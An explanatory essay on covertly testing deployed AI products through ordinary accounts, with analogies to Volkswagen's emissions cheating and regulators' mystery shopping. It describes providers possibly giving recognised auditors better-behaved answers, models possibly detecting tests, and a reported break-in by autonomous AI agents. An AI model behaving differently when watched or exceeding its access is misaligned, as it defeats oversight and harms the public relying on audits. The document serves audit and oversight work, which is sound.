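# Covert mystery-shopper testing of deployed AI products by auditors and regulators

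## What is covert mystery-shopper testing of AI products, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In covert mystery-shopper testing, a regulator, hired auditor or academic tests an AI product through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the provider (the company that runs the product and controls what each account receives) which users are testers. The name comes from retail, where a mystery shopper poses as a customer and notes how the staff behave. The aim is to learn what the product does for the public when nobody at the company knows an examiner is there.

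In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University made the same attempts to get harmful content from ChatGPT through the programming interface (API) that OpenAI offers to developers and through the chat window that the public uses. They succeeded in 62% of runs through the API but only 38% through the chat window. An auditor with access only to the API could not have known that the public was getting different responses.

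Nothing in this case suggests trickery, and the difference favoured the public. The chat app usually served a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues had tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one, so they could not tell whether the different model or the app's extra safeguards explained the result. They had also reached the API through a broker that resells access to many companies' models, which leaves some doubt about what they were testing there. Still, auditors can't assume that a result from one access route holds for another, because the provider decides which model and safeguards each uses.

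### The model and the product

A model is a trained network, a fixed set of numbers that turns one text into another. A deployed product is the service people use, which combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, memory of earlier chats and routing that decides which model answers. According to Steel and colleagues, a provider can use the app to screen the user's message, put hidden instructions in front of it, check the user's age, stop an answer halfway or insert a crisis helpline. These measures are all optional, so two products built on one model can protect their users very differently. Safety tests of the model therefore provide little information about how well either product protects its users.

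Other studies have also found differences between chatbots' web interfaces and their APIs. *Dual Standards*, a study of how ChatGPT and Gemini handle sensitive statements, found that the web versions of both moderated 18% of responses, compared with 13% for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested whether two generations of ChatGPT would feed conspiratorial or disordered thinking, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. It found large differences between the API and the chat interface, and concluded that API testing alone is not enough to judge how chatbots affect people.

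They also found that one API endpoint reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart, so the date of a test matters as well as the route. Providers change products without changing their names, and sometimes they announce that they will. For example, *Silent Updates* (2026) quotes Google's documentation for a Gemini alias, a standing name that developers can call to reach whichever stable model is the latest.

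Published safety results don't close this gap, because outsiders can rarely connect them to the product on sale. *Silent Updates* found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results. But *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documents of 13 providers and found that none documented all three things needed to make that connection: a label for the version the company had evaluated, a visible identifier for the version it was serving, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation.

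All of this is ordinary commercial practice. It gives auditors a reason to test what customers receive by using an ordinary account, even if they don't suspect the provider of anything.

### What a provider can see and change

A provider could also recognise auditors and deliberately treat them differently from ordinary users. It can see the account's age and history, the network address each request comes from and, on a paid plan, the payment details. A request through an API also carries an access key, a string of characters that identifies the caller. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) notes that such keys let a platform give different callers different levels of access. The questions can also reveal a tester, since an ordinary user is unlikely to send two hundred variations on one dangerous request or work through a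 well-known set of test questions.

Most of what makes up the product can vary by account too, including the model, the hidden instructions, the strictness of the filters, the memory and the age restrictions. Providers have good reasons for this, such as giving paying customers stronger models, applying tighter filters for minors, and releasing a new version to a small share of users first. But the same controls would let a provider recognise an auditor and give that auditor special treatment, meaning better-behaved output than other users get. Researchers call this fairwashing when the purpose is to make a system that breaks the rules look compliant.

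Official audit access is access that a provider grants to a known auditor. The provider can easily recognize the auditor, because it issued the access key, and it also sets the terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent example. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The case shows how much an official audit can depend on what the audited company chooses to make available, though it doesn't mean OpenAI misled the researchers.

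Even a careful auditor probably can't reliably spot doctored answers just by studying them. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and had a simulated auditor judge whether each reported answer was the model's real response to the question or its response to a different input. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive. The classifiers were far simpler than a commercial chatbot, but the finding fits common sense, because a well-made false answer looks like a real one. A covert account gets around this problem by giving the auditor a second view of the product, one that the provider didn't set up for them.

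### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved well only when it was being tested. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road, for about $69,000 according to the team's own slides, CAFEE (2019). Over five routes in California, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW X5 stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads. Yet both Volkswagens had been under the limit on the official test cycle in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The government's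 notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure as the signals from which the cars' software detected a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during testing, in about 590,000 cars of model years 2009 to 2016, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen admitted the scheme in September 2015 and in January 2017 agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

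Researchers exposed the scheme by comparing their own results from ordinary cars on ordinary roads with a laboratory result. They didn't need to read Volkswagen's code or get its permission. Covert testing of AI products uses the same method.

The analogy with Volkswagen is weaker than it first looks, though. Volkswagen's software could recognise the test procedure but not who was driving, and it was in cars already sold, so investigators could go back and examine it. An AI provider runs the product on its own machines, can look at who is asking, and can change the system the next day. A car emitting 35 times a fixed legal limit needs explaining, whereas the gaps between chat windows and APIs described above are around a factor of two or less and could result from ordinary product decisions. Even with results as large as Volkswagen's, Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their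 conclusions to the three cars they had driven. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by the California regulator CARB, recounts that Volkswagen's admission came only after the two agencies had investigated further and demanded an explanation.

### Has an AI provider done this?

No published evidence shows an AI provider recognising an auditor and serving that auditor a better-behaved product. The argument for guarding against this possibility is that providers have the means and motive to do it.

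Besides the means just described, platforms have a motive to mislead auditors. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) points out that a platform facing legal sanctions gains by looking compliant on the interface it provides for audits, whatever its users see. The paper also cites two incidents. Researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and similar inconsistencies were found in Meta's advertising systems. I would not rely heavily on either incident, because both concern social media platforms rather than chatbots, and a faulty or incomplete data feed can produce the same discrepancies as deliberate deception.

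The risks of giving auditors special treatment may deter some providers, but similar risks did not deter Volkswagen, whose affected cars go back to model year 2009. Engineers would have to build the special treatment, colleagues would have to keep quiet about it, and discovery could harm the provider far more than a bad audit result. A separate worry is that a model may detect that it is being tested, even if the provider has not decided to treat auditors differently.

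### Breaking a rule and failing to match

People who propose covert testing often conflate compliance checks, which test whether a product breaks a rule, with consistency checks, which test whether it matches what the auditor was shown.

Suppose a law forbids chatbots to give children instructions for self-harm. To check compliance, a tester opens an ordinary account of the relevant kind, asks for such instructions, and records the answer. The tester judges the answer against the law, so the check requires nothing from the provider and no second answer for comparison. To check consistency, an auditor also needs official audit access. The auditor asks the same questions through both channels at about the same time and looks for differences larger than chance and ordinary product design would produce. This check uses the provider's behaviour towards the auditor as the standard.

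Either check can fail while the other passes, and the McGill figures give a feel for this if one lets the developer API stand in for official audit access. Gemini gave up harmful content in 62% of runs through the API and 67% in its consumer app. That is close agreement, so a consistency check would raise no alarm, and yet the product did badly by both routes. ChatGPT, at 62% and 38%, would fail a consistency check although its public version was the safer of the two. (Neither figure establishes a breach of law. Steel and colleagues took their categories of harm from Bill C-34, which the Canadian government had introduced only that month.)

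Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have the auditor test separately whether the platform is unfair and whether it is manipulative, and return a verdict on each. They think that discriminating and concealing discrimination call for different legal responses, and that current rules often blur the two. Concealment is a much more serious accusation and much harder to prove, because the auditor has to rule out every innocent reason for a mismatch. A compliance check doesn't require this. If the provider failed to recognise the tester, it hardly matters what it would have shown an auditor it did recognise. Such a check is usually enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the public is protected, and I suspect it provides most of the practical value of covert accounts.

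### Other methods under the same name

The term "mystery shopper" has no settled meaning in the literature on auditing algorithms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses it for crowd-sourced audits, in which real users report what a platform shows them or install a browser extension that collects it. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, uses it for audits in which the auditor creates accounts with chosen characteristics and tests them on the live system. That is closer to what the institute calls a sock-puppet audit, where computer programs impersonate users. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal did this by having 100 bots watch TikTok videos and recording what the app recommended to them.

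In a covert test, as the term is used here, the tester chooses what to ask and the provider doesn't know that the person asking is a tester. A crowd-sourced audit, in which people donate their everyday chats, meets only the second condition. Its strength is that the accounts are real, with real histories, so the provider has little to identify them as part of an audit. But the auditor can't choose the conversations, and may wait a long time for one that bears on a particular rule.

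Sock-puppet audits overlap with covert tests. A test run through an ordinary account without the provider's knowledge is covert whether a script or a person types the questions. The McGill team used browser automation to run fresh accounts in the consumer apps. Scripts can repeat the same question hundreds of times with one detail changed, which few human testers would tolerate, but they are less realistic. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes sock puppets as at best a proxy for individual users, and rates crowd-sourced evidence of real experience more highly. The gap between sock puppets and real users may be larger for chatbots than it was for news feeds, because a fresh account has no memory of earlier conversations, and a product may behave differently after months of talking with someone.

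## What has been proposed, and how could covert answers expose special treatment of auditors?

Most proposals for covert testing predate today's chatbots. Regulators and researchers developed them for social media feeds, search results and price comparison sites, where the company also controls what each user sees.

### Spot checks, user panels and covert queries

The discussion paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum presents mystery shopping through purpose-made accounts as an option for auditors who can't get official access to a system. British regulators had already used similar methods. The Competition and Markets Authority had used digital mystery shoppers to study how people buy through comparison sites, and the communications regulator Ofcom spot-checked the user interfaces of the comparison tools it accredits. The Advertising Standards Authority created digital avatars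 to see whether children were being shown online gambling ads.

Checks like these require almost nothing from the company, but they can't explain what they find. The forum suggests that regulators could treat a test of outputs as a first step before a technical audit of the data and code, because outputs can show that something is wrong without showing why. (The paper is meant to start a discussion, and it warns readers not to take it as policy.)

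A spot check can be unannounced without being covert. If a regulator sends a request through an access key that the provider issued, the provider has no time to prepare, but its software can still detect the key and treat the request differently. An AI provider may not need notice to change its behaviour, so surprise alone may not prevent special treatment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a regulator could run a crowd-sourced audit with a panel of ordinary users. Its model is Citizen Browser, for which the news organisation The Markup paid more than 2,000 Americans to install a browser that recorded what they saw on Facebook and YouTube. Such a panel is expensive because the regulator has to recruit a representative sample of the population and build separate collection software for each platform. The Markup's developers had to keep rewriting their software as Facebook changed its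 pages. The institute also wants regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt audits.

It also considers a cheaper version, in which the platform itself records the panel's experience and reports it to the regulator, but the regulator then has to trust that report. The institute's suggestion that platforms help auditors simulate users with particular characteristics has the same weakness, because a platform that helps set up a test profile knows which profile is the test.

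The institute comes close to proposing a consistency check when it discusses an interface built only for Ofcom. Ofcom would have to trust that the interface returned the same results as the website, or scrape the website (collect its contents with a program) to check. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) turned that comparison into a method in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*. They argue that auditors should covertly query a platform as regular users, "like mystery shoppers", and look for inconsistencies with what the platform tells them officially. This requires official access, ordinary accounts, and some knowledge of how the two sets of answers should relate.

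Recent work on frontier AI companies, whose models are at or near the state of the art, has concentrated on giving auditors more inside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that rely on deep, secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, with auditors taking less on trust at the higher levels, and aims eventually to rule out deception as well as honest error. It acknowledges that tests without special access have value but expects non-public information to become more important, partly because developers might use some dangerous systems only internally or offer versions with fewer safeguards only to certain customers. A tester with an ordinary account couldn't reach either kind of system.

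A brief search found no proposal from 2025 or 2026 that explicitly calls for using covert accounts to check frontier AI products. It could easily have missed some, but the idea doesn't seem to be prominent in the current debate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the options under debate range between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of auditors who are more independent but see less. Covert accounts would be useful under either arrangement. Even if embedded evaluators can examine systems that never go on sale, a covert tester can check whether the product on sale behaves like the one they saw.

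### Two sources and the link between them

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues imagine a regulator who wants to know whether a platform obeys a rule and can ask only a limited number of questions, using two sources. Source A is the official interface, which is a convenient way to get the data she needs, but the platform knows who is asking and may alter what it returns. Source B is whatever an ordinary user can see, collected by hand or by a program that behaves like a user. The platform does not alter this data, but collecting it is slow and it may have little to do with the rule.

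To compare the two, the regulator needs to know what B implies about A. The paper calls this link a proxy. Formally, it is a function φ that takes a set of answers from each source and gives the probability of the official answers given the user-side ones:

φ(S_A, S_B) = P(S_A | S_B)

If this probability falls below a threshold, the regulator treats the two sets of answers as inconsistent.

If the proxy is perfect, as when the official interface is just a more convenient way to read the website, A can honestly give only one answer. With a proxy no better than guessing, any answer A gives is compatible with whatever users see. Many real cases fall in between. The paper mentions a study of YouTube that identified controversial topics by which discussion groups Reddit had banned or quarantined. That is a reasonable guide, but what counts as controversial will sometimes differ between the two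 sites.

### If she can check the official answers, she can do without them

The paper's central theorem is that if a regulator can use source B to verify every answer from source A, the official interface, she doesn't need A. To verify an answer, she must be able to work out from B what the honest answer would be. If she can do that for every answer, she can reconstruct all the answers she would have requested from A and use them in the same calculation. Her conclusion is then just as accurate as it would have been if A were honest. However, she may need many observations from B to reconstruct one answer from A, and the theorem only holds if she can make all the queries this requires.

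The second theorem is the contrapositive of the first. If the regulator needs A, then she can't use B to verify every answer from A, because otherwise she could do without A. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that she can then only trust the official interface blindly.

"Blindly" seems to me too strong a word for some of these cases, because the definition requires the regulator to be able to check every answer. Suppose an official interface reports how often a chatbot refuses a certain question and how many complaints the company has received about it. The regulator needs the interface for the complaints, which users can't see, but she can check the refusals from an ordinary account. If those figures turn out to be false, she has good reason to doubt the complaint figures too.

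With a poor proxy, the auditor cannot detect made-up answers. The paper proves that a platform that knows her questions and the rule can invent a compliant set of answers that nothing users see will contradict.

The converse of the first theorem doesn't hold either, because the regulator may be able to do without A even when she can't verify it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show this with a simple model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The official interface used each person's true sex. The user-side source gave only a first name, from which the regulator could guess the sex correctly 69.1% of the time. In the official data, the rate of high-income predictions for one sex was 0.252 times the rate for the other. The guesses from names gave a ratio of 0.360, which is 43% too high.

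She couldn't have confirmed the official figure that way. But both figures are far below 0.8, the usual threshold for this kind of discrimination, so she would have reached the right verdict using names alone. This is encouraging for compliance checks, because rough evidence from ordinary accounts can establish a large violation even if it is too rough to show that the company lied about it.

### The video site

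The paper also simulates a video site with 1,000 creators. A randomly chosen third are privileged and earn $0.10 per view, while the rest earn $0.01. The rule is that pay should follow popularity, so the regulator calculates how often the less popular creator in a pair also earns less. The site passes if this happens in more than 80% of pairs. The true figure is 77.6%, so the site should fail.

Source A reports each creator's popularity and total earnings. Source B shows the views and pay rate of each video. The regulator can multiply the two, add up the results for all of a creator's videos and get the earnings that A should have reported. This is a perfect proxy, and when the platform is honest both sources give 0.776. (A real site would be unlikely to show visitors what it pays per view, so the simulation makes checking easier than it would normally be.)

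Now suppose the platform lies about 20% of the privileged creators, reporting their earnings at the ordinary rate through its official interface. This lifts the figure above 0.8, and the site passes. Its actual payments haven't changed, so a regulator using B still gets 0.776 and finds the violation. If the platform instead exaggerates the earnings of a few ordinary creators, the site looks worse at first, because the figure is lowest when half the creators appear to be privileged.

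With unlimited queries the regulator could just use B, so the paper limits her to about 200. She can ask A about a creator, which improves her estimate of whether the site is fair, or she can ask A and then look up the same creator's videos through B, which uses more of her budget but can reveal a lie. If she spends 46% of the budget on questions to A alone and the rest on cross-checks, her estimate has an error margin of 10% and she has a 0.96 chance of finding at least one inconsistency. She couldn't improve one of these figures without making the other worse.

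A rough calculation shows why so few queries can be enough. If a third of creators are privileged and a fifth of those are hidden, the answers are false for 67 creators, or one in 15. A regulator who picks creators at random needs to cross-check about 47 of them to have a 0.96 chance of finding a false answer. She has about 108 queries for this, a little over two per creator, so the result seems to depend on each cross-check taking very few queries. If she had to look up 30 videos for each creator, she could check only three or four creators and would probably miss the false answers.

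### Can the auditor trust the ordinary accounts?

All of this assumes that the platform doesn't manipulate source B. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues list this assumption first among their work's limitations and call it essential. An auditor who sees only manipulated data cannot produce a reliable audit without some further assumption.

The theorems show what an auditor can learn if an ordinary account escapes notice, but they don't show that it will. That assumption is fairly safe for a public web page that looks the same to every visitor. It is less safe for a chatbot, which writes each answer for a particular account that the provider can examine.

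A failure of this assumption would be hard to spot, because a provider that recognised the covert accounts could give them the same improved answers as the official auditor and pass the consistency check. A match is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch too large to be chance, which shows that the two routes differ in some way. A match could mean either that the provider treats everyone alike or that it has found the testers.

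### When the same question gets different answers

Chatbots also make the comparison harder. A creator's earnings on the video site are a fixed number, so one mismatch proves that something is wrong. A chatbot's answers are usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a product refuses a dangerous question nine times out of ten, whoever asks. An auditor who asks once through official access and once through an ordinary account will see one refusal and one answer 18% of the time, even though the provider treats both the same.

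The auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers. She asks the question repeatedly by each route, scores every reply (for example, as a refusal or an answer) and tests whether both sets of scores could plausibly come from the same system. When designing the test, she has to decide how many repeats she needs and how to rule out innocent causes of a difference.

Several statistical tests of this kind already exist for a related problem. Resellers sell access to other companies' models, and a dishonest one can advertise an expensive model while serving a cheaper one. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues in which 45.83% of the services advertising leading brands failed a check of whether their replies matched the advertised model. The audit tested resellers rather than developers, so the figure doesn't show that developers deceive auditors.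 But a reseller's customer, much like a covert auditor, has to decide from the replies alone whether two routes lead to the same system.

*KBF* (2026) describes a method based on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor first finds such facts that the genuine model recalls consistently. She then asks the reseller's service about them and counts how many answers match. She uses a binomial test, which calculates how likely a given number of successes is by chance, to judge whether the count is too low for the genuine model. Across 16 commercial services and eight families of models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller. It raised no false alarms when the two models were the same.

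That result is impressive, but a provider could also treat auditors specially by giving them the same model with stricter hidden instructions or an extra filter. A test of factual knowledge would probably still find a match, because the underlying model is the same. To detect this special treatment, the auditor has to score the behaviour she is worried about.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a more flexible test called LINEUP, whose guarantee against false alarms holds for any method of scoring replies. The auditor has an ordinary conversation with the reseller's service. At certain points, she sends the conversation so far, including the reseller's replies, to the official model several times. She ranks the reseller's next reply among the official answers by how typical each is of that model. If the reseller is honest, its reply is another answer from the same model, so it is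 equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 official answers, it should rank as the least typical only one time in 20.

The auditor repeats this at several points and combines the results using a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1925. She takes the probability of a result at least that unusual at each point, adds up the logarithms and multiplies the total by −2. A large value means that the replies as a whole were too unusual to attribute to chance. For example, three results that would each occur one time in ten aren't remarkable alone, but chance would produce a combined value at least as large as theirs only about 3% of the time.

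A covert audit of a provider reverses the roles, because the auditor trusts the ordinary account and suspects the official interface. The ranking still works, since it only tests whether the replies come from the same source. But LINEUP tests the whole configuration of the service as well as the model, so ordinary differences between a developer API and a consumer chat app could easily produce a positive result. That result would be much stronger evidence of special treatment if the provider had promised that official access reproduces the consumer product.

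A reseller can't see the questions that the auditor sends to the official model, but a provider runs both the official access and the ordinary accounts. If the same unusual conversation arrives through both, the provider could connect them and identify the tester. The auditor could instead ask different questions on the same subject, but then some of the difference in the answers would come from the questions.

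Auditors can also fool themselves by adjusting a test until it finds something. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the auditor develops the test and its thresholds on services whose models are known, then applies both unchanged to the suspect service. A covert auditor could similarly compare ordinary accounts with one another first, to measure how much answers vary without special treatment, and set the threshold for an alarm before looking at the official answers.

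### A platform that waits until the audit is over

Later research considers a platform that behaves well during the audit and changes its model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the new model must give the same answers to every question the auditor asked, since the auditor could easily ask them again. The platform can change everything else. An audit counts as manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers must be close to the audited one on the property being measured, such as fairness between two groups.

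They prove that if the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions works better than choosing them at random, because the auditor cannot use one answer to predict another. Their experiments on common types of model also found that more flexible models were easier to manipulate in this way. They hope their results will persuade policymakers to give regulators more than the ability to ask questions and read answers.

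The proof concerns models that give yes-or-no answers to a finite set of possible inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to chatbots. But a chatbot is a very flexible model, so I wouldn't expect its answers to a short list of clever questions to show how it behaves on all other inputs.

Covert testing would make this strategy harder for the platform. In the framework used by Godinot and colleagues, the platform can preserve its answers to the audit questions because it knows which questions were asked. If the questions came from ordinary accounts that it couldn't link to the auditor, it wouldn't know which answers to preserve. The auditor could also keep asking after the official audit ended. With a chatbot, she would again have to compare distributions of answers, because a change in a single answer could be due to chance.

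The 2026 experiments by Goyal and colleagues help show where those extra questions are most useful. When a simulated auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's inner workings. Inside access mattered more for catching a language model's lies and for spotting manipulated answers, which the auditor had to judge without a second source for comparison. If the same holds for chatbots, auditors could use covert accounts to measure how a product treats the public without the provider's help, but they would still need official access to prove that the provider had doctored its official answers.

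## How do regulators of other industries use covert customers?

Regulators have sent people posing as customers into banks, shops and letting offices for decades. Most of these programmes check compliance. They differ in who plays the customer, how much the firm knows beforehand and what happens if the firm fails. An authority testing AI products covertly would have to decide the same things.

### Bank advice in Britain

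The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, uses mystery shoppers to find out what firms tell customers. The FCA's *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* (2019) explains that customers may be sold unsuitable products, and that it is very difficult to establish afterwards what a firm told a genuine customer. A mystery shopper can avoid this problem by recording the conversation.

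The shoppers can be the FCA's own representatives or people hired by a market research firm. They pose as potential retail customers, either to the financial firm being tested or to an agent that sells on its behalf. The FCA records the calls and meetings, and expects the work to follow the code of practice of the Market Research Society, a professional body. The handbook provisions are guidance and create no special right of entry, which the FCA hardly needs because any member of the public can walk into a bank and ask for advice.

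The FCA may tell firms in advance which issue it is looking at when it uses mystery shopping to examine one practice across a range of firms. It can also combine mystery shopping with focused visits when it has particular concerns about a single firm, but there is no mention in the handbook of advance notice of the issue in that case.

As a compromise, a regulator can announce the issue it is checking without identifying its shoppers. A bank that knows the regulator is checking pension advice can't give better advice only to the shoppers, so it has to improve its advice to everyone or risk a poor result. Any improvement helps customers while it lasts, but it makes the measurement less reliable because the shoppers may see better advice than customers usually get.

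The best-known results come from the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, which arranged 231 visits to six banks and building societies in 2012. Prestage's *A mystery solved* reports that 11% of the visits ended in unsuitable advice and that in another 15% the adviser gathered too little information. If the visits were spread evenly, each firm received fewer than 40, of which about four ended in unsuitable advice. Four recorded conversations can justify a closer look at a firm, but they are weak evidence of how often its advisers go wrong.

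The trade publication International Adviser reports that, after the mystery shopping exercise, the FCA fined Santander UK £12.4 million in 2014 for widespread failings in investment advice. The FCA used mystery shopping again for mortgage advice in 2015 and found that some firms gave advice with little or no structure. However, International Adviser searched the FCA's website and found only a handful of such exercises, none of which assessed financial advice as a whole.

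The FCA can use what its shoppers record for supervision and enforcement, and can share it with the firms. The handbook doesn't require the FCA to choose between these uses before it sends shoppers in, which makes it easier to start with a broad survey and follow up on the worst results.

### Under-age tobacco purchases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs covert checks on a far larger scale. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 authorized it to inspect tobacco retailers, who may not legally sell tobacco to anyone under 21. The FDA's *The 5 Ws of Undercover Buy Compliance Check Inspections* describes the procedure. A person under the legal age tries to buy a tobacco product while an inspector supervises. The shop fails if it makes the sale or doesn't ask for photo identification from a buyer young enough to need it.

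Most inspectors work for states, territories and Native American tribes under contract with the FDA, which hires private companies where it can't reach an agreement with a state agency. All inspectors complete FDA training and receive an FDA commission. They collect evidence and send it to the FDA, which decides whether the shop broke the law. According to the FDA's list of contracts, Alabama's public health department has received about $21 million for this work since 2010, including a $1.3 million award for a contract starting in May 2026.

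The retailer gets no warning, and neither the buyer nor the inspector reveals who they are during the visit. If the inspector reports a sale, the FDA sends the shop a notice soon afterwards, before it has finished reviewing the evidence. Prompt notice is fairer to the retailer, who might otherwise not remember the day.

A first violation normally brings a warning letter. The FDA's *Advisory and Enforcement Actions Against Industry for Selling Tobacco Products* lists maximum fines that rise with each repeat, from $365 for a second violation within 12 months and $727 for a third within 24 months to $14,602 for a sixth within 48 months. A shop with five or more repeated violations within 36 months can temporarily lose the right to sell tobacco. The FDA publishes the outcomes in a searchable database, including inspections that found no violations, and warns that a shop's absence from the database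 doesn't mean it complies.

*Need for FDA to Take Strong Action on Retailers Selling Tobacco*, a news report on Drugs.com, counts more than a million inspections of tobacco retailers between 2010 and 2020, covering about 74% of 360,000 shops at least once. More than half of the states inspected at least 90% of their retailers, while Nevada inspected 32%. *FDA Could Take Stronger Enforcement Action Against Tobacco Retailers*, a report by the HHS inspector general, concluded that the FDA could be tougher on shops with a history of violations.

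Even a million inspections over ten years works out at fewer than three per shop. The FDA can impose the heavier penalties only for repeated violations within two to four years, so it has to return soon after a violation, which it typically did within a year. One visit can produce more than one violation, but a shop that sells to teenagers every week could still go a long time without accumulating enough violations for a sales ban.

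The programme was still running in 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Posts Webinar for Tobacco Compliance Outcomes Database* (2026). Action News Jax's *‘Pretty shocking’: Jacksonville leads US in stores cited for underage vape sales* reports a recent failure rate of about one in five in Jacksonville, Florida, where clerks sold tobacco or nicotine products in 190 of 966 checks between January and October. An online vape shop compiled the figures from the federal records. The national rate is probably lower, because Jacksonville made the news for having more shops cited for under-age vape sales than any other city.

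Such a large programme is possible partly because each test requires little judgement. The contractor only has to record whether the clerk sold cigarettes to a buyer under 21, so contractors in Alabama and Alaska can apply the same standard. Few rules about chatbots are that clear. Two trained testers could disagree, for example, about whether an answer encourages self-harm.

### Matched pairs in housing

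Housing investigators look for discrimination with matched-pair tests, in which two testers alike in all but one trait make the same request. They need two testers because the breach is a difference in how people are treated. A landlord who tells a Black applicant that nothing is available may be telling the truth, so one visit can't show discrimination.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has sponsored national paired-testing studies of housing discrimination since the 1970s. For *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Researchers sampled recently advertised homes and sent a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester to ask about each one. The two testers were the same sex and of similar age, and the researchers assigned them equivalent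 finances and housing needs. Each tester separately recorded what the agent said and which homes the agent showed them.

Outright refusals were rare. Minority testers were generally as likely as white testers to get an appointment and to hear about at least one available home, but agents then told Black renters about 11.4% fewer units than equally qualified white renters and showed them 4.2% fewer. For Hispanic renters the gaps were 12.5% and 7.5%, and for Asian renters 9.8% and 6.6%. Black homebuyers heard about 17.0% fewer homes than white homebuyers and saw 17.7% fewer. Most people treated this way would not have known, because they could not see how agents treated similar white customers.

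A single pair of testers can still give a misleading result, because another customer may take the flat between their visits or the second tester may meet a more helpful agent. Such accidents can favour either tester, so the researchers also counted the cases in which the minority tester did better. If white testers do better much more often than minority testers do, luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Chance differences can also mislead an auditor comparing two chatbot accounts.

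The national study measured the housing market and was not meant to build cases against particular landlords. The Justice Department and private fair housing groups use paired tests to build such cases, and can take the results to court. Landlords get no notice of an individual test and may first learn of it when someone files a complaint.

The private groups can do this largely because of *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. Havens owned apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia. A local fair housing group sent it two testers, Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white. Havens repeatedly told Coleman it had no apartments available, but told Willis it did.

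The court ruled that Coleman could sue, rejecting Havens's argument that she had suffered no injury because she had never wanted an apartment and had expected to be lied to. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person" because of race that a home is unavailable when it is available. The court reasoned that Congress had given everyone, including people who didn't intend to rent, a right to truthful information about housing. Havens had violated Coleman's right, but it had told Willis the truth, so he had no claim as a tester.

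The court also let the fair housing group sue on its own behalf, because the alleged practices had impaired its counselling and referral services and forced it to spend money countering them. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend that part of the ruling to organisations that merely spend money opposing something.

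Coleman won because a particular statute protected any person from a particular lie, so the decision does not allow every tester to sue. A tester who got a harmful answer from a chatbot would need a law that gave her a comparable right, and a rule requiring providers to take reasonable care would probably not be enough. Public regulators have less need of *Havens* because they can usually enforce their own rules without showing that they were injured.

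### Calls to doctors' offices

American health insurers publish directories of the doctors whose treatment they cover, and many entries are wrong. Patients call an entry a "ghost" listing when the doctor has moved, has left the insurer's network or takes no new patients. The simplest way to find ghost listings is to call and ask for an appointment.

In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee posed as customers and called 120 mental health listings from 12 Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the federal insurance for older people, in six states. A third of the listings were inaccurate, had numbers that didn't work or led to calls that nobody returned. The staff could get an appointment only 18% of the time.

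Regulators have since made such calls compulsory. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health programmes, issued a rule on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Most states pay private insurers to manage Medicaid. As issued, the rule requires each of these states to commission annual "secret shopper" surveys of the insurers, starting with contract periods that begin in or after July 2028. The firm making the calls must be independent of both the state's Medicaid agency and the insurers being tested.

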